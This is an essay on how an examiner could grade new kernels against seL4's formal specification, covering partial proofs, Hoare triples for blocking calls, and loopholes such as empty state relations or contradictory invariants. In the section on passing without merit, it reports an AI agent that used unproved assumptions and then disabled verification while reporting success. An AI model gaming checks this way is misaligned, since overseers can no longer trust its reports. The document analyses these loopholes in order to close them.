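Suppose the toy kernel has three calls, which take a free page, give a page back and count the free pages. The author has proved the calls for taking and counting pages correct, using the invariant that no page is on the free list twice. The unproved call adds a page without checking whether it is already listed. If the list is 1, 4 and a program gives back page 6 twice, the list becomes 6, 6, 1, 4. The kernel now reports four free pages instead of three, and hands out page 6 for each of the next two requests. Both proved calls now give wrong results, even though their proofs are valid and cover two thirds of the calls.

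The problem is worse in seL4, where most invariants are interrelated. The verification team learned to be wary when the kernel's designers justified an assumption by saying that the kernel never did a certain thing, because the team usually had to prove a new fact about the whole kernel before using that assumption.

The last part of a proof can also reveal many of the defects. When Klein and colleagues wrote their experience report, they had proved 474 of seL4's 518 C functions and found 97 defects. The total later reached 144, so if both figures count defects in the same way, about a third were found after 92% of the functions had been proved. Counting proved lemmas is even less informative than counting proved functions, because an author can split one lemma into ten.

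An unfinished proof is more useful if it establishes one property for every call than if it fully verifies only some of the calls. Suppose the author proves that all three toy calls preserve the invariant that each page is either on the free list once or in use by exactly one program. Then the kernel can never give the same page to two programs, even if nobody has proved that it counts free pages correctly.

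Alternatively, the author could disable the unproved calls, and the examiner could grade the remaining kernel against a specification that omits them, much like seL4's static separation specification. This would give a complete theorem about a smaller kernel, but programs that need the missing calls would not run on it.

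## Would a kernel that passes do what its users expect?

If a candidate kernel's proof is complete for every system call, the kernel obeys the abstract specification. But people who write programs for seL4 work from its reference manual, which describes the system calls in English. They will get what they expect only if the specification agrees with the manual, and Sison points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026) that nobody has proved that it does.

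### From the manual to the specification

A proof needs something more precise than English. A *Hoare triple* has the form

{P} f {Q}

and means that if P is true before f runs, Q is true when f finishes. For the toy kernel, one triple is

{page 4 is the only free page} take a page {the answer is 4 and no page is free}

Proofs about user programs rely on triples of this kind. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) verifies a library that developers use to build systems from isolated components on seL4. The library's main loop calls seL4_Recv to wait for the next message or signal, then handles it. The proof of this loop assumes a set of triples about seL4's system calls, and nobody had shown that seL4 satisfies them.

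The existing proofs show that the C code does what the abstract specification does, and that the specification never crashes and preserves its invariants. They don't show that the specification does what users expect. Suppose it gave a thread the wrong *badge*, the number a receiver uses to identify where a signal came from. Every kernel object would still be well formed, so the invariants would hold, and refinement would require the C code to give the same wrong badge. A candidate kernel would also have to give the wrong badge to pass. Users would have noticed an error this obvious long ago, but they could have missed a subtler one.

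### A call that waits

If a signal is already waiting when a process calls seL4_Recv, the call needs only one kernel entry. Even this case required new lemmas, because the existing ones were too general about the state that matters to the caller. Sison's group also had to show that the call changes nothing else the caller can see.

If no signal is waiting, the call spans at least two entries, and usually many more:

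1. Process A calls seL4_Recv. The kernel blocks A and runs something else.
2. Other processes make system calls, and interrupts arrive. There can be any finite number of these entries, and none of them has anything to do with A's call.
3. Process B calls seL4_Signal, which unblocks A.

To A, all of this looks like one function call, so A's programmer needs one triple for the whole sequence. Write a for the part of the kernel's state that concerns A, and b for the part that concerns B. The plan is to prove three triples that fit together:

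{P(a)} A blocks {R(a) ∧ P′(b)}

{R(a) ∧ P′(b)} unrelated entries {R(a) ∧ P′(b)}

{R(a) ∧ P′(b)} B signals {Q(a) ∧ Q′(b)}

P and Q are what A's programmer assumes about seL4_Recv, P′ and Q′ are what B's programmer assumes about seL4_Signal, and R describes A's state while it waits.

The triple for unrelated entries goes furthest beyond functional correctness, because it requires that nobody else's activity disturbs A. In the definition Sison uses, A's part of the state includes its capability table, its memory mappings and the status of the notifications it can use. In a well-formed Microkit system, no other process should hold the capabilities to change most of this. If unrelated entries could disturb A anyway, Sison would call seL4 incorrect, even though its code would still refine its specification.

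According to Trustworthy Systems' *Closing the Kernel-Userland Gap*, no kernel project in the literature has proved such a property for a call that waits for another process. The closest case Sison found was a CertiKOS call that waits for input or output. The xv6 proof looks like an exception, because its console theorem covers a command in which one program waits for another's output.

By July 2026, the group had proved that the part of the specification that handles seL4_Recv leaves most of the caller's state unchanged, returns the right badge if a signal is waiting, and correctly records the caller as blocked if no signal is waiting. The group had not yet dealt with the scheduler. Sison described the proofs as almost complete for some motivating cases. Next, the group plans to cover the other calls that the Microkit uses, and eventually the rest of the manual.

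This work only has to be done once, because a candidate that passes inherits the triples, like the security properties, as long as enough of the state is observable in its theorem. But if a triple is false, the maintainers will presumably correct the specification, and developers whose candidates passed the old version will have to repair their proofs.

### Splitting the kernel's steps

Sewell's project to divide each kernel entry into smaller steps addresses the same gap. Suppose thread Y is waiting for a message and thread X sends one. In the current specification, X's kernel entry also completes Y's system call by writing the message into Y's registers and memory. Someone verifying Y's program has to find the end of Y's call inside X's kernel entry.

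The integrity theorem also needs an exception that lets X write to Y when Y is waiting for a message from X, because X normally has no right to modify Y.

In Sewell's version, if a sender X is already waiting when Y calls seL4_Recv, the kernel takes these steps:

1. Check Y's arguments and find the endpoint (the object through which threads exchange messages).
2. Remove X from the endpoint's queue.
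3. Fetch the message from X.
4. Save the message to Y.
5. Clean up X's reply capabilities if necessary.
6. Update Y's scheduling state if necessary.

X fetches the message in one step, and Y saves it in another. The call that sends a reply and then waits for the next message can take more than ten such steps. To verify Y's program, one could read only Y's steps in order, much like an ordinary program. The integrity theorem could become simpler and stronger, because each thread would modify only what it controls.

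The small steps, run in sequence, must give the same result as the original specification so that seL4's refinement proof still applies. An examiner should still grade against the original, because grading against the small steps would tie a candidate more closely to seL4 by requiring it to pass through the same intermediate states. Once someone proves the two specifications equivalent, the split version would also apply to any candidate that refines the original.

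In September 2025, Sewell reported that he had proved this equivalence but that later changes had broken the proof. He had mostly finished showing that the intermediate states satisfy the kernel's invariants. He still had to do the new integrity theorem and the method for picking out one thread's steps, and he could not say when he would finish. The abstracts for the September 2026 seL4 Summit do not mention the project.

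### Passing without merit

Even if the specification matches the manual perfectly, a candidate kernel might pass without obeying it. The author could be cheating, or an AI agent could have found the easiest way to get a proof past the checker. The table lists the main ways a kernel could pass without obeying the specification and how an examiner could block them.

| Way to pass | Does seL4's theorem exclude it? | Rule for the examiner |
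|---|---|---|
| Choose a state relation that matches no states, or a projection that hides what the kernel does | No | Require a proof about a real initial state, and inspect the projection |
| Choose invariants that no state satisfies | No | Require a proof that a real initial state satisfies them |
| Add axioms, or assume that unproved code works | Partly: code needs a proof or an explicit assumption | Accept only assumptions on a fixed list |
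| Change the theorem | No | Fix every definition that the theorem uses |
| Do nothing | Yes, if every call returns | Treat a call that never returns as a failure |

#### The initial state

An empty state relation should fail because it leaves the kernel's initial states unmatched. But seL4's own proof has assumed that the initial states match, without proving it. *KernelInit_R* (2020), a source file from Data61, the Australian research organisation that then maintained the proofs, contains axioms that every initial state of the design specification matches one of the abstract specification and that the initial states satisfy the invariants.

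These axioms are a reasonable shortcut for people verifying their own kernel in good faith, but a candidate kernel's author could exploit them. If the state relation is empty, the first axiom holds only if the kernel has no initial states. A theorem about every run from an initial state then covers no runs.

seL4's developers later added a safeguard. Data61's *Init_R* (2021) proves that the state relation matches at least one pair of states, in which the object heap is empty and almost every number is zero. In a note on the change, Buckley (2021, *refine*) calls this a good sanity check, though weaker than a proof about the kernel's real initial states.

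The safeguard would not detect invariants that contradict each other, because its two states do not satisfy the invariants. Suppose someone writing the toy list program can't prove that its call works, and adds one invariant that page 6 is on the list and another that page 6 is not on the list. No state satisfies both, but the proof of each call may assume both. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they can now prove that the call is correct.

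The examiner should therefore ask for a specific initial state and a proof, without axioms, that it satisfies the invariants and matches an initial state of the specification. This proof would not show that the candidate's boot code produces that state. The xv6 proof avoids the problem by starting at power-on. It would take less work to boot the candidate, save its memory just before the first user program runs, and compare that with the state in the proof.

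#### Assumptions about code

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of Arm assembly that the proof takes to be correct. They mainly enter and leave the kernel and access hardware directly. A reply in the forum thread *Which code is verified?* explains that the proof starts from a list of kernel entry points. Every C function they call must have a proof or an explicit assumption, so a candidate's author cannot simply leave a difficult function out.

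However, the author could rewrite that function in assembly and assume it works. A malicious author could also make the entry code jump to code outside the proof whenever a register holds a secret number.

The examiner can't ban assumptions altogether, because every kernel needs some assembly. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had the same problem supervising AI agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for verification. One agent could not complete its proofs, so it used pragma Assume, which makes SPARK's prover accept a statement without proof, and reported success. Philipp prohibited this, but the agent then switched off verification for many pieces of code. Philipp could not prohibit that too, because SPARK cannot model some code, such as network socket handling.

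A kernel examiner is in a better position because the hardware operations that need assembly are known in advance. The examiner can list them, write the assumption for each, and require a proof for everything else, but somebody still has to read the candidate's assembly.

Checking virtual memory also requires human judgement. A kernel's own memory accesses go through page tables, which the kernel can change. The seL4 proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and justifies this by proving certain conditions. But seL4's developers chose those conditions, and the proof checker cannot detect a missing one. If a candidate maps its own memory differently, the examiner has to work out the right conditions again.

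#### The theorem and its definitions

The candidate's author must not be able to edit the theorem or the definitions in other files that determine its meaning. For example, if the author could redefine which part of a state is observable, the theorem could keep its exact wording and require almost nothing. The examiner therefore has to check the proof using a clean copy of those definitions.

#### Doing nothing

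A *safety* property forbids something bad, while a *liveness* property requires something to happen eventually. A kernel that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, which is why a silent kernel can satisfy the xv6 console theorem. seL4's specification, however, gives the effect of each call, so a candidate that returned from every call without delivering messages would fail because the receivers' registers would hold the wrong values.

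A call that never returns is harder to exclude. Refinement requires the code's possible outcomes to be a subset of the specification's. A call that loops forever satisfies this because it has no outcomes, and the empty set is a subset of every set. Every entry into seL4's own code ends, but an examiner should explicitly require this of the kernel being graded. The simplest way is to count an endless loop as a failure, since the step condition already forbids the code to fail where the specification cannot. The CertiKOS theorem includes such a rule.

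Hoare triples don't close this gap, because they apply only to calls that finish.

### Defects that survived a proof

Philipp's project also shows that software can have defects even after an honest proof. Its software includes encryption, secure network protocols and a chat client, and AI agents wrote all but 1,800 of its 77,700 lines of code. SPARK's prover accepted all 49,280 proof obligations, but the software still had defects.

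One mistake was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It comes in several sizes, which pack different numbers of message bits into each coefficient. The agent's code always packed two, which is right only for the smallest size. The code passed the official test vectors for that size, and only the vectors for larger sizes revealed the mistake.

Another was in SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. Both sides calculate session keys by hashing several values in a fixed order:

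standard: hash(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

agent: hash(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The initial handshake does not use these keys, so it appeared to work. The error became apparent when the agent's program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

The agents had proved only that both modules were free of run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. They had not specified what the code should compute, so the prover could not check the results. The study is therefore poor evidence that defects survive a proof against a full functional specification. If anything, it supports grading with an existing specification. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable standards, and a proof against such a standard would have exposed the swapped values.

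An existing specification can still contain an error like the one in FrodoKEM, where the most familiar case is correct but others are wrong. The CertiKOS specification was wrong about the memory that program loading uses, and the refinement proof did not reveal the error. Testing against independent software is a good defence, because an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both. For a kernel, the natural equivalent of OpenSSH is software that other people have already compiled for seL4.

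A theorem can also cover too few situations. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) criticises OSS-Verify for this. In that project, Anthropic and its partner Theorem had agents prove that open-source libraries do not crash. OSS-Verify takes its specifications from *fuzz harnesses*, short programs that developers use to test a library on random data. A harness typically calls the library's functions in one fixed order.

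Lim and colleagues give an example of a library that opens a block of data, reads it in pieces and closes it. The read function should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it limits each request to the block's total size. The harness opens the block, reads once and closes it. The first read starts at the beginning, where the two limits are equal, so the proof succeeds. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end.

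Across 29 libraries, the original harnesses used an average of 22.1% of the available functions. Lim and colleagues had agents write more general harnesses that can make calls in any legal order, which raised the average to 89.3%. Testing with these harnesses revealed new bugs. Nobody has yet proved the corresponding theorems, which is harder because it requires an invariant that holds after any sequence of calls.

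seL4's refinement theorem covers every sequence of kernel entries, so a bug like this could not hide in a second call. An examiner could lose that advantage by choosing a narrower target. It would be tempting to grade candidates directly against the triples that the Microkit needs, because they leave out most of seL4's internal design, such as the order of sibling capabilities. But the Microkit uses only some of seL4's calls, and restricts which capabilities each process holds. A kernel could satisfy all of those triples and still fail on a system built in another way.

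### What a pass leaves ungraded

The abstract specification sets no time limits, so a kernel can pass and still be slow. Real-time systems also need a bound on how long any call can take. For seL4, this bound comes from a separate analysis, and Heiser (2026) knows of no other kernel with memory protection that has a sound one. A candidate would need its own analysis, which would have to be updated when the code or hardware changed. At the 2026 summit, Heiser's group reported that it was re-establishing the bound for a newer version of seL4 on 64-bit RISC-V.

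Boot code also remains outside seL4's proof. At the same summit, Daniel Schwyn proposed that a separate program run before the kernel, decide how to divide the machine's resources, and give the kernel a list of them. This would make the kernel's required initial state easier to specify. An examiner could then supply the same pre-boot program to every candidate kernel, though each kernel would still have to turn the list into its own data structures.

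The proof also assumes that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality theorem covers information stored in the kernel but not what programs can learn from timing. For example, one program can sometimes tell which memory another has used by timing its own memory accesses. seL4's time protection should prevent this, but its proof is unfinished and depends on hardware features that most processors lack.
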